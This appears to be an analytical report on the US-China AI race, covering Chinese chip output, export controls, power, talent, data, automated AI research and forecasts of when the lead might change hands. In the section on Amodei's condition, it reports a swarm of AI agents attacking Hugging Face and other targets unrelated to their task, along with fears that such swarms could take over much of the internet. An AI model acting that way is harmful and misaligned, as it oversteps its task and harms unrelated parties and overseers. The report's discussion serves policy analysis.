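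Huawei said in September that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). McGuire had expected the 960 to be the first Huawei chip to outperform Nvidia's H200. Even with the earlier launch, Huawei will still need HBM to make many of these chips.

### How far Chinese developers have switched

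Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90%. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Developers have made more progress in using Chinese chips to serve customers than to train models. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it had also used them for some of the training. According to a leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculated that these could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's current customers and do much of the later training, but found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for the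 initial training, which takes the most compute.

TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data center in Inner Mongolia. The company intends to use them to serve customers and has no current plans to train models on them. The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for them.

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can also train a large model from scratch. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham infers from their limited memory that they were similar to the Ascend 910B, an older Huawei chip, and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of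 Kimi K3's in about 49 days, though it might take from 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model close to the frontier on Chinese chips, but it would have time for far fewer experiments than one using GB300s.

### Do export controls delay self-sufficiency or hasten it?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued for selling more chips to China. Feng reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models would be* that Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek optimized its models for Huawei's chips. Huang also called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that it is three to four years behind.

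Nvidia has a commercial interest in these arguments. China provided 20% to 25% of the company's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, customers based in China still provided about 8%, or $7.9 billion, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

People without Nvidia's interest have made similar arguments. An article from Brookings argues that the United States should sell China highly capable chips, though not its best ones, to weaken China's incentive to develop its own. It warns that if Huawei's chips became nearly as good as American ones, developers in other countries might build their AI systems around Huawei too. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

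Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls. China's Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund both came years earlier, and Chan himself notes that in 2014 China set a goal of becoming a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. China would have tried to become self-sufficient anyway, but the controls almost certainly increased the effort. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022, the year of the first broad controls, to $7.3 billion in 2024.

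The effect of export controls on China's chip output depends on what they restrict. Restrictions on finished chips create customers for Huawei and force Chinese laboratories to work with its software. Epoch thinks this could start a cycle in which laboratories find faults, Huawei fixes them and more developers switch. Huang's concern about DeepSeek therefore has some basis. Restrictions on chipmaking machines and HBM, by contrast, limit how many chips Huawei can make, regardless of demand. Patel and colleagues report that China asked the United States in trade talks to relax its HBM controls, which suggests that those controls are hurting China. For now, the delay to manufacturing probably matters more than the boost to demand, because Huawei already has more orders than it can easily fill.

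Selling more American chips to China might do little to hold back Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had approved its export, so Chinese chipmakers have a protected market whatever the United States does. Industry observers quoted by the state-owned Global Times call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them.

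The sales would, however, help Chinese AI developers immediately. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it couldn't produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that the controls at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. But a delay of several years could matter a great deal if AI advances fastest during those years.

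## Do electricity, talent and data favour China?

China generates more electricity than the United States, trains more scientists and has more internet users. People who expect China to lead often cite these strengths. The electricity and the scientists could help a great deal if China had enough chips, but they do little to make up for its chip shortage.

### "China is going to win the AI race"

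The best-known forecast of this kind came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who told the Financial Times at a London conference in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." He complained that American states might bring in "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidizing electricity for companies that ran Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Mediaite's *Nvidia Chief Makes Blunt Prediction on Who Will Win AI Race* quotes him as saying "Power is free." Nolan (2025) reported that he also blamed Western cynicism and the export controls.

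Huang softened the claim within hours, saying in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital that America win. A week earlier he had said that the United States was "well ahead today". He never explained what winning meant or when it would happen, so nobody can check the forecast.

Nvidia would profit from everything Huang recommended. With fewer rules and more power plants, its American customers could install more chips. Looser export controls would reopen a Chinese market that he had valued at $50 billion and expected to grow by 50% a year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that he met President Trump and Republican senators a month after the London conference and said the restrictions had not slowed China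 down.

Huang is still arguing for chip sales to China. He resigned in November 2026 but returned 11 days later at Trump's urging. On December 1 he told Congress that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia now has little business in China and could regain a lot. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reported that in the quarter to October 2026 the company sold China $2.4 billion of the data center chips that Washington had licensed, about 2% of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them.

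*Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) contains two opposing views of Huang's claim. Sean Starrs of King's College London called it "self-interested alarmism". Greg Slabaugh, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, thought it could prove right. Huang may have an interest in making the claim, but his reasons for it could still be good.

### When does power matter more than chips?

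China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that China has less electricity per person, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Neither point matters much for AI, because a developer needs new power at a particular site, and China is very good at providing that. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, writes that China has added at least 20 times as much power as its AI sector will probably need in the next five years. Chinese data centers can pay less than half the American rate for electricity and go from planning to operation in months instead of years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*.

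But a country can only use this power for AI if it has chips to run. If it has N chips that need w watts each, including cooling and networking, and W watts to run them on, the number it can run is

min(N, W/w).

Extra electricity helps a country only if it has more chips than it can power. Its power supply then limits how many it can run, so it matters how much work each chip does per watt. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference* quotes Huang telling investors, "You still only have one gigawatt of power in a one-gigawatt datacentre."

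China is short of chips, not power. All the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need only 1.8 gigawatts, even at the 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia uses. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 gigawatts alone. China would need about 30 gigawatts to run as much AI compute as the United States has, roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. It could probably supply that much power, but Huawei would take 16 years to make the chips at the rate expected for 2026.

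Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. If one of Nvidia's B300 chips needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, it uses about $1,400 of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Halving that price would save $700 a year on a chip that costs about $40,000. The subsidies that Huang complained about mostly help Chinese companies afford less efficient chips.

### Could the American grid hold back American AI?

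The United States may be closer to running out of power for its chips. Analysts at Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the American data centers due in 2026 would be late or never built (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Developers had planned at least 16 gigawatts, so 8 to 11 gigawatts would open on time if the delays affected large and small sites equally. At two kilowatts each, the 5.9 million AI chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts. Many of those chips will go abroad, but chips from Google and other companies need power too.

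According to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), the United States has enough electricity overall and struggles mainly to get it where it is needed. Developers are also short of transformers and batteries, some of which they import from China.

*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the insurance broker Howden found data centers' demand for power growing by 19% a year and the grid by only 2%. Data centers are only one part of total demand, so the shortfall is smaller than these rates suggest. If they used 5% of American electricity, growth of 19% would add about 1% to total demand each year, or half of what the grid adds. At 10% they would need nearly all of the grid's growth, and at these rates their share would double in four or five years. Technology companies are already building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid.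 They can also build data centers in allied countries, as they have in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

If a power shortage kept a third of American chips idle, America's advantage in compute would fall from about seven to one to less than five to one. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that would eventually shorten America's expected lead by about two months. China would still need far more chips to close the gap.

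Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks energy will matter more in the long run. In a paper reported by Chow (2026), he and two co-authors compare the countries on five layers borrowed from Huang: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. They put the United States well ahead in chips and infrastructure and China ahead in energy and applications. They argue that cheap open models have helped Chinese industry adopt AI faster, and that China could end American dominance within 10 to 20 years.

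The argument that electricity favours China is plausible because China may well have solved its chip problem by the late 2030s, and power would then limit both countries. The argument that China will benefit from applying AI more widely is weaker as a forecast about models. Widespread use helps a developer build better models only if it brings in money or useful data. The leading Chinese AI companies still earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and open models that factories can run for free may not change that.

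### Who has the researchers?

Huang has said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China. The AI Futures Project notes that China graduates twice as many PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States. Slabaugh points out that half of the authors at a leading computer vision conference in October 2025 worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 17% at American ones. But computer vision is one of China's strongest fields, so the conference figure probably overstates the country's share of AI talent in general.

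Some prominent researchers have also returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu. But Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025, a loss of about 2% a year. Some of the other 13 may have gone somewhere other than China. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so American laboratories benefit from Chinese education too.

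Chinese laboratories find it hard to lure back researchers who have left China. According to Qian, they pay about an eighth as much as American laboratories and have less compute for trying new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

These figures are evidence against the claim that Chinese talent is returning home in large numbers, but they reveal little about people who never left. DeepSeek showed that China can train excellent researchers itself. Low pay also lets employers hire more people on the same budget. A few returnees can make a large difference, as Yang has at Moonshot, even if most of their colleagues stay in America.

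### What would more researchers achieve?

The AI Futures Project forecasts that a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, so it thinks that even two to four times as many would barely help China. In the forecast, AI systems do the research. They generate ideas much faster than people could, but they have to test them on the same number of chips, so most of the ideas have to wait.

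A simple formula shows what the result implies for China. Suppose the speed of progress is

speed = L^β × C^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and C is the compute they have, both relative to the United States. With compute fixed, 1,000^β = 25, so β is about 0.47. The table gives China's speed as a multiple of America's.

| China's compute relative to America's | Equal number of researchers | Twice as many | Four times as many |
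|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| One-seventh | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Half | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

With a seventh of America's compute, China would need about nine times as many equally good researchers to progress at the same speed. With half as much compute, it would need just over twice as many. Talent could therefore decide the contest only if China came close to the United States in compute.

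Chinese models have kept up better than the table suggests, partly because the formula leaves out what a follower gains by copying. The formula also assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. If the benefit fades as research teams grow, the first doubling could do so by much more than 1.38 times. But Chinese researchers already have few chips each, so adding researchers might help less there than in America.

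The 25-fold figure is itself a forecast, and nobody has run such an experiment. As further evidence, the AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If OpenAI divides its budget well between the two, the formula would give a β of only one-seventh, and doubling the number of researchers would make progress just 10% faster. But some of that compute serves customers, so researchers probably contribute more than this estimate implies.

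### Why raw data counts for less

Slabaugh also expects China's 1.4 billion people and huge online platforms to give its developers more data. Kai-Fu Lee made a similar argument in 2018, before large language models were widely used.

Laboratories in both countries get most of their text for pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, from the same internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, according to Qian. Chinese platforms such as WeChat hold much more, but they block other companies' web crawlers and have little reason to share with competitors. No single laboratory therefore has access to all of China's data.

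Developers have also moved compute from pre-training to post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute was 67% in early 2024 and would fall to 7% by late 2026.

Post-training needs a different kind of data. To teach a model to repair software, for example, developers need a working copy of a program, a fault to fix and a test of whether the repair worked. Experts have to design these practice environments and make sure the model can't pass the test without fixing the fault.

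Qian writes that companies producing specialized data are much less developed in China than in the United States. Gradient Flow argued in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories had relied on distillation instead of investing in their own data, which limited how capable their models could become. It also described America's advantage in coding agents as large and not shrinking.

This weakness may be easier to fix than the chip shortage. China has plenty of engineers who could design tasks, and they cost less to hire. But laboratories still need chips to train models on the new tasks.

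### Are many laboratories harder to outrun than a few?

Another possible Chinese strength is the number of companies building models, which Qian's arguments about electricity, talent and data don't cover. Gul argues that China will stay near the frontier even if one or two of these companies fail, and that successes will keep coming from unexpected places. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Zhipu out of Tsinghua University. The electronics company Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year its models handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

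There is good evidence that China's strength extends beyond a few companies. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis that listed more than a dozen Chinese organizations publishing high-performing models. On the Arena, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories outranked the best open American model. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that more companies are still joining and compares the newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

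Having many laboratories helps most if they try different things. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied more than 6,000 model filings with Chinese regulators and found that private companies, not the state, drive development. The leading developers were pursuing specialized models instead of all scaling up language models in the same way. Gul thinks Chinese companies may each beat American ones at something, as ByteDance has in video generation, even if none of them builds the best model overall.

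But the laboratories also compete for the same scarce chips, which China allocates inefficiently, according to RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025). Suppose that luck makes the progress of equally equipped laboratories vary with a standard deviation of two months. On average, the best of 12 would then be about 1.6 months ahead of the best of three. If the 12 had to split the compute that the three would have used, however, each would have a quarter as much. That would set each back by six and a half months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The larger group would then come out ahead on average only if the standard deviation were more than eight months.

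Dividing China's chips among dozens of companies makes it harder for any one of them to build a better model than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Chinese laboratories reduce this disadvantage by publishing their models and methods, so that each can build on what the others discover, but American companies can use those discoveries too. Gul's argument is therefore a good reason to expect China to stay close behind, since no single failure or sanction would remove all its developers. It is a much weaker reason to expect China to overtake the United States, because that would require one of those developers to build a better model than the American companies.

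## What if AI research is automated, or the United States slows down?

China has stayed about seven months behind the United States on average since 2023 because models in both countries have improved at roughly the same speed. If AI takes over most AI research, though, the country with more chips will probably pull further ahead. If American companies deliberately slow down, China will gain ground, but perhaps less than many people expect, because it learns so much from American models.

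### How automation could widen the lead

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, argues that this process favors whoever has the most compute. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to more efficient methods that get more out of the same chips. Once models do the research themselves, more compute also lets a developer run more of them as researchers.

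The formula that relates research speed to researchers and compute implies that a developer with seven times as much compute and the same number of human researchers progresses almost three times as fast. If AI does the research, the extra compute also provides seven times as many researchers, so the developer progresses seven times as fast.

That is probably too high, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If both had equally good AI, this might make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast. China would then fall almost six months further behind every year. It has not fallen behind at anything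 like that rate since 2023, so the estimate only makes sense as a forecast of the effects of automation and better security.

Automation would also make each month of the lead represent more progress. At the AI Futures Project's 25-fold speed-up, a seven-month lag would equal almost 15 years of progress at the old pace.

### Leaks, bottlenecks and borrowed models

One objection is that new methods leak. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that even a government determined to stop leaks would struggle, because many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without phones. Leaked methods help a follower keep up, but the follower still has fewer chips to use them on.

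The theft of a finished model would be more serious, because the thief would get AI researchers as good as the owner's. Parrack cites 2024 RAND research and concludes that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. Parrack estimates that China has a ninth of America's compute, so it could run only a ninth as many copies of a stolen model. Theft could immediately erase the American lead, but it would not be enough by itself to put China ahead.

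Chips limit how many experiments can be run, which is a good reason to doubt that automating research would speed up progress enormously. This limit does little to weaken the case for an American advantage, since the country with more chips can test more ideas.

Followers can also use the leader's models for their own research, as Anthropic says Alibaba has done with Claude. But they can use only the models that American companies release. A head start like the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview becomes more valuable as research speeds up.

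CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, found no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off as AI research is automated, and warned that new data might not settle the question. If progress levels off, Chinese laboratories will find it easier to catch up.

### Why the date matters

Forecasters who expect automated research before 2029 usually expect the United States to stay ahead, because they think China won't have enough chips by then. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly.

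A later date improves China's odds, but they may still not be good, because Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in 2030 even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, and training runs are growing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that by concentrating its chips in one laboratory, China could match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly 300,000 to 500,000. But by 2030 a single frontier model might require millions. A delay therefore helps China only if its chip supply grows faster than the largest training runs.

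ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. It notes that Amodei had already published a version of the argument in January 2025. If the decisive period keeps moving later, forecasts of an American win that depend on an early date will become less convincing.

### Amodei's condition

Amodei called for slower progress partly because, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He wants companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe and let outsiders check it, but he doesn't want development to stop.

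Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as the American lead allows. If they slow down any more, he writes in a passage quoted by Qian, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He therefore wants to widen the lead through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Many American politicians think any slowdown is too risky. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

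Companies have long used this argument to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Chinese commentators are suspicious of Amodei's side as well. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. But the argument that China would carry on could be correct whatever the motives for making it.

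### Would China simply carry on?

Suppose China is seven months behind and American progress slows to a fraction u of today's pace. If China keeps up its present pace, it catches up after 7/(1 − u) months. The last column of the table takes into account that China benefits less from following as the gap narrows. It uses the same illustrative values as before, with Chinese laboratories able to manage 80% of today's American pace alone and each month of lag adding 2.9 percentage points.

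| American pace, compared with today's | Months to parity if China keeps its pace | Months to parity if China slows as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | never |
| 75% | 28 | 56 |
| 50% | 14 | 18 |
| 0% (a complete pause) | 7 | 8 |

If the United States slowed by 10%, China would close about half the gap and then stop gaining. If the United States paused completely, China's dependence on American models would delay it by only about a month, because it could keep learning from the models already ahead of its own. The outcome depends mostly on how fast China could progress alone. The United States would lose its lead only if it progressed more slowly than that for long enough.

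There is some early evidence that Chinese laboratories slow down when they can learn less from American models. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

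In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that blocking distillation soon affects post-training, and so the smaller updates between major releases, while losing compute affects the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. An American slowdown would cut off some of what China learns from the United States but would not reduce its supply of chips, so Moonshot's compute shortage is a poor guide to the effects of a slowdown.

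Beijing might also slow its own companies down for its own reasons, though nobody can rely on that. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their first rules on generative AI. Regulators cared mostly about political content then, but Sheehan thinks they could use the same system against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

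### What limits on compute and automation would cost

ChinaTalk considered two kinds of American slowdown in December 2026. In one, the government limits what companies can use to develop their models, such as compute or AI that does research. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a large cut in compute would set American companies back by fairly few months.

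The table shows how the American lead would change if American laboratories gave up some of their compute and their effective compute then kept growing 13-fold a year. It starts from IFP's estimates of the lead, which are 13 months without distillation and 6.5 months with it. Each column is based on a different assumption about China's gains from following.

| Compute given up | Lead without fast-following | Lead if following always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if following always recovers half |
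|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.7 months | 3.2 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | none | 3.2 months |

ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks right for a cut of about half but doubtful for a much deeper one. It also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the growth is only fivefold a year, giving up half would set the United States back just over five months, which is most of the lead. A fixed ceiling on compute would be worse for the United States than a single cut, because the setback would grow every year as Chinese companies added chips.

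In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes limiting automated research by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if companies kept it up. All these delays are shorter than seven months, so the proposal seems to meet Amodei's condition, but the longest would leave a margin of only two months.

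### What delayed releases would do

In ChinaTalk's other case, American companies develop models as fast as before but test them for longer before releasing them. The effect on China's lag depends on how much Chinese laboratories learn from released models. If the extra testing delayed each release by six months, laboratories that learn nothing from releases would stay seven months behind the newest American models, but would be only one month behind the released ones. Laboratories that depend completely on releases would stay seven months behind the released models and fall 13 months behind the newest ones.

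ChinaTalk expects that delaying the release of American models would preserve the United States' true lead and perhaps widen it. A Chinese model might still become the best one available to the public while American companies kept much better ones private. American companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to their Chinese rivals.

### Where this reasoning is weakest

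Delaying releases slows China least where its laboratories can learn without them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sell their customers' prompts and the answers they receive as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning may not help much. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions. Spies and departing employees can also pass on secrets about unreleased models, and a company that holds a finished model for six more months has to protect it for that much longer.

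A bigger problem is that Chinese models may soon be able to speed up research. If American models began to do so in the summer of 2026, Chinese models with a seven-month lag would follow in early 2027. Chinese laboratories would then need American models less. If the United States restricted automated research, it would hold back the process most likely to turn its compute into a larger lead, while China could use that process freely.

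ChinaTalk's estimates can't fully account for automated AI research, because they are based on how capabilities grew with compute when people did most of the research. China's chip shortage would still limit how many automated researchers it could run. But the argument that the United States would lose little by slowing down is stronger for delays of a few months than for restrictions that last for years.

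### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies they supported that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian argues that people who want to get ahead first will always find another Chinese strength to worry about, so the moment to slow down may never come. Some of them also want to widen the lead through recursive self-improvement, one of the main things pacing is supposed to restrain.

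How large a lead the United States would need depends on what the slowdown is for. Amodei writes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A year or two is longer than the present lead, even allowing for unreleased models, and the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain from tighter controls would only just cover it. Lifland, whose group, the AI Futures Project, is mainly concerned about losing control of AI, thinks that making AI safe will take many years. If he is right, no lead the United States could realistically build would be enough. He therefore wants the country to pause now and negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail, he would have it resume as slowly as it can without losing.

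Parrack argues that America's real protection is its ninefold advantage in compute, not the few months' lead in models that people focus on. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. The United States could also speed up again if China got ahead. At 1.9 times China's speed, an American developer three months behind would catch up in just over three months. But this would work only if the government noticed in time and the export controls held, and China would have the more dangerous models until the American developer caught up.

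People who want to extend the American lead first reply that a larger lead would make an agreement with China easier to reach. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that the Communist Party is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably ahead. Anthropic agrees and adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends both extending the lead and using talks with China to prepare joint guidelines and ways to check compliance.

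A larger lead may not have this effect. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and that American data centers depend on Chinese components.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, convincing Beijing that advanced AI threatens China too would do more to make a slowdown safe than extending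 the US lead by a few months.

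## When do forecasters now expect the lead to change hands?

Most forecasters who have addressed the question since 2025 expect American models to stay ahead until about 2030. Some think China will be roughly level by then, and a few think it could take the lead in the 2030s. Forecasters rarely give probabilities, but in January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

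### The main forecasts

Lin was speaking at a summit in Beijing. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic there, while Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, doubted that China was catching up at all.

Several analysts outside the laboratories have also made forecasts. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, published *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* in 2025. On October 28, 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence published a forecast for 17 industries, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan covered in *«بلومبرغ إنتليجنس»: الصين مرشحة لقيادة نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030*. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, who wrote a well-known book on China's strengths in engineering, explained in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* why he no longer expects China to win in the long run. A contributor to the compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario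 had taken a more favorable view of China's chances in 2025.

| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Main condition | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | A lasting Chinese lead in AI | Unlikely by 2030 | The US keeps up its pace | Sells security intelligence |
| *AI 2027* compute forecaster, 2025 | A Chinese lead in compute and models | Serious chance after 2030 | China masters EUV; US runs short of power | None obvious |
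| Lin Junyang, January 2026 | A Chinese company passing the American leaders | Under 20% in three to five years | Compute | Works for Alibaba |
| Yao Shunyu, January 2026 | China catching up | Realistic in three to five years | Chipmaking machines | Works for Tencent |
| Tang Jie, January 2026 | The current gap | May be widening; no date | None given | Zhipu had just gone public |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The American lead in 2028 | 12–24 months or a few months; no probabilities | US policy on chips and distillation | Competes with Chinese developers; wants tighter controls |
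| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Technological leadership in AI | Shared by 2030 | China narrows the chip gap | Sells research to investors |
| Dan Wang, November 2026 | The long-run winner | No longer favors China | Compute | None obvious |

The formula for catch-up time shows how much faster China would have to progress than the United States. A developer seven months behind in January 2026 would draw level in three years if it progressed 19% faster than the leader, or in five years if it progressed 12% faster. Yao's forecast therefore requires China to be 12% to 19% faster for the whole period. Bloomberg Intelligence's date requires a smaller speed advantage. If China were two to seven months behind in October 2026 and progressed 4% to 14% faster, it would draw level by the end of 2030.

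China has been catching up with the United States on some measures. On the index that Sebastian Raschka used, its lag fell from 4.3 months with DeepSeek's R1 to 2.1 months with Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two years later, so Chinese developers progressed about 10% faster than American ones. At that rate they would draw level in 2028. But there was no such gain on Epoch AI's index, and a follower usually slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

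### What Chinese researchers expect

Lin and Yao were asked at the Beijing summit whether the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. That puts the deadline between January 2029 and January 2031. They may have answered slightly different questions, because the "leading company" could be the one with the best models or the one with the biggest business.

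News reports also differ on which companies Lin had in mind. The Decoder named OpenAI and Anthropic, while OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* named Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The difference matters because the American companies keep overtaking each other, so a Chinese company could pass OpenAI while Google or Anthropic kept the lead for the United States.

Lin called his figure of 20% "highly optimistic", so his best guess was presumably lower. A 20% chance spread evenly over five years is about 4% a year, and over three years about 7% a year. He based the estimate on China's shortage of compute, and saw one possible way around that shortage, designing the next generation of models and chips together.

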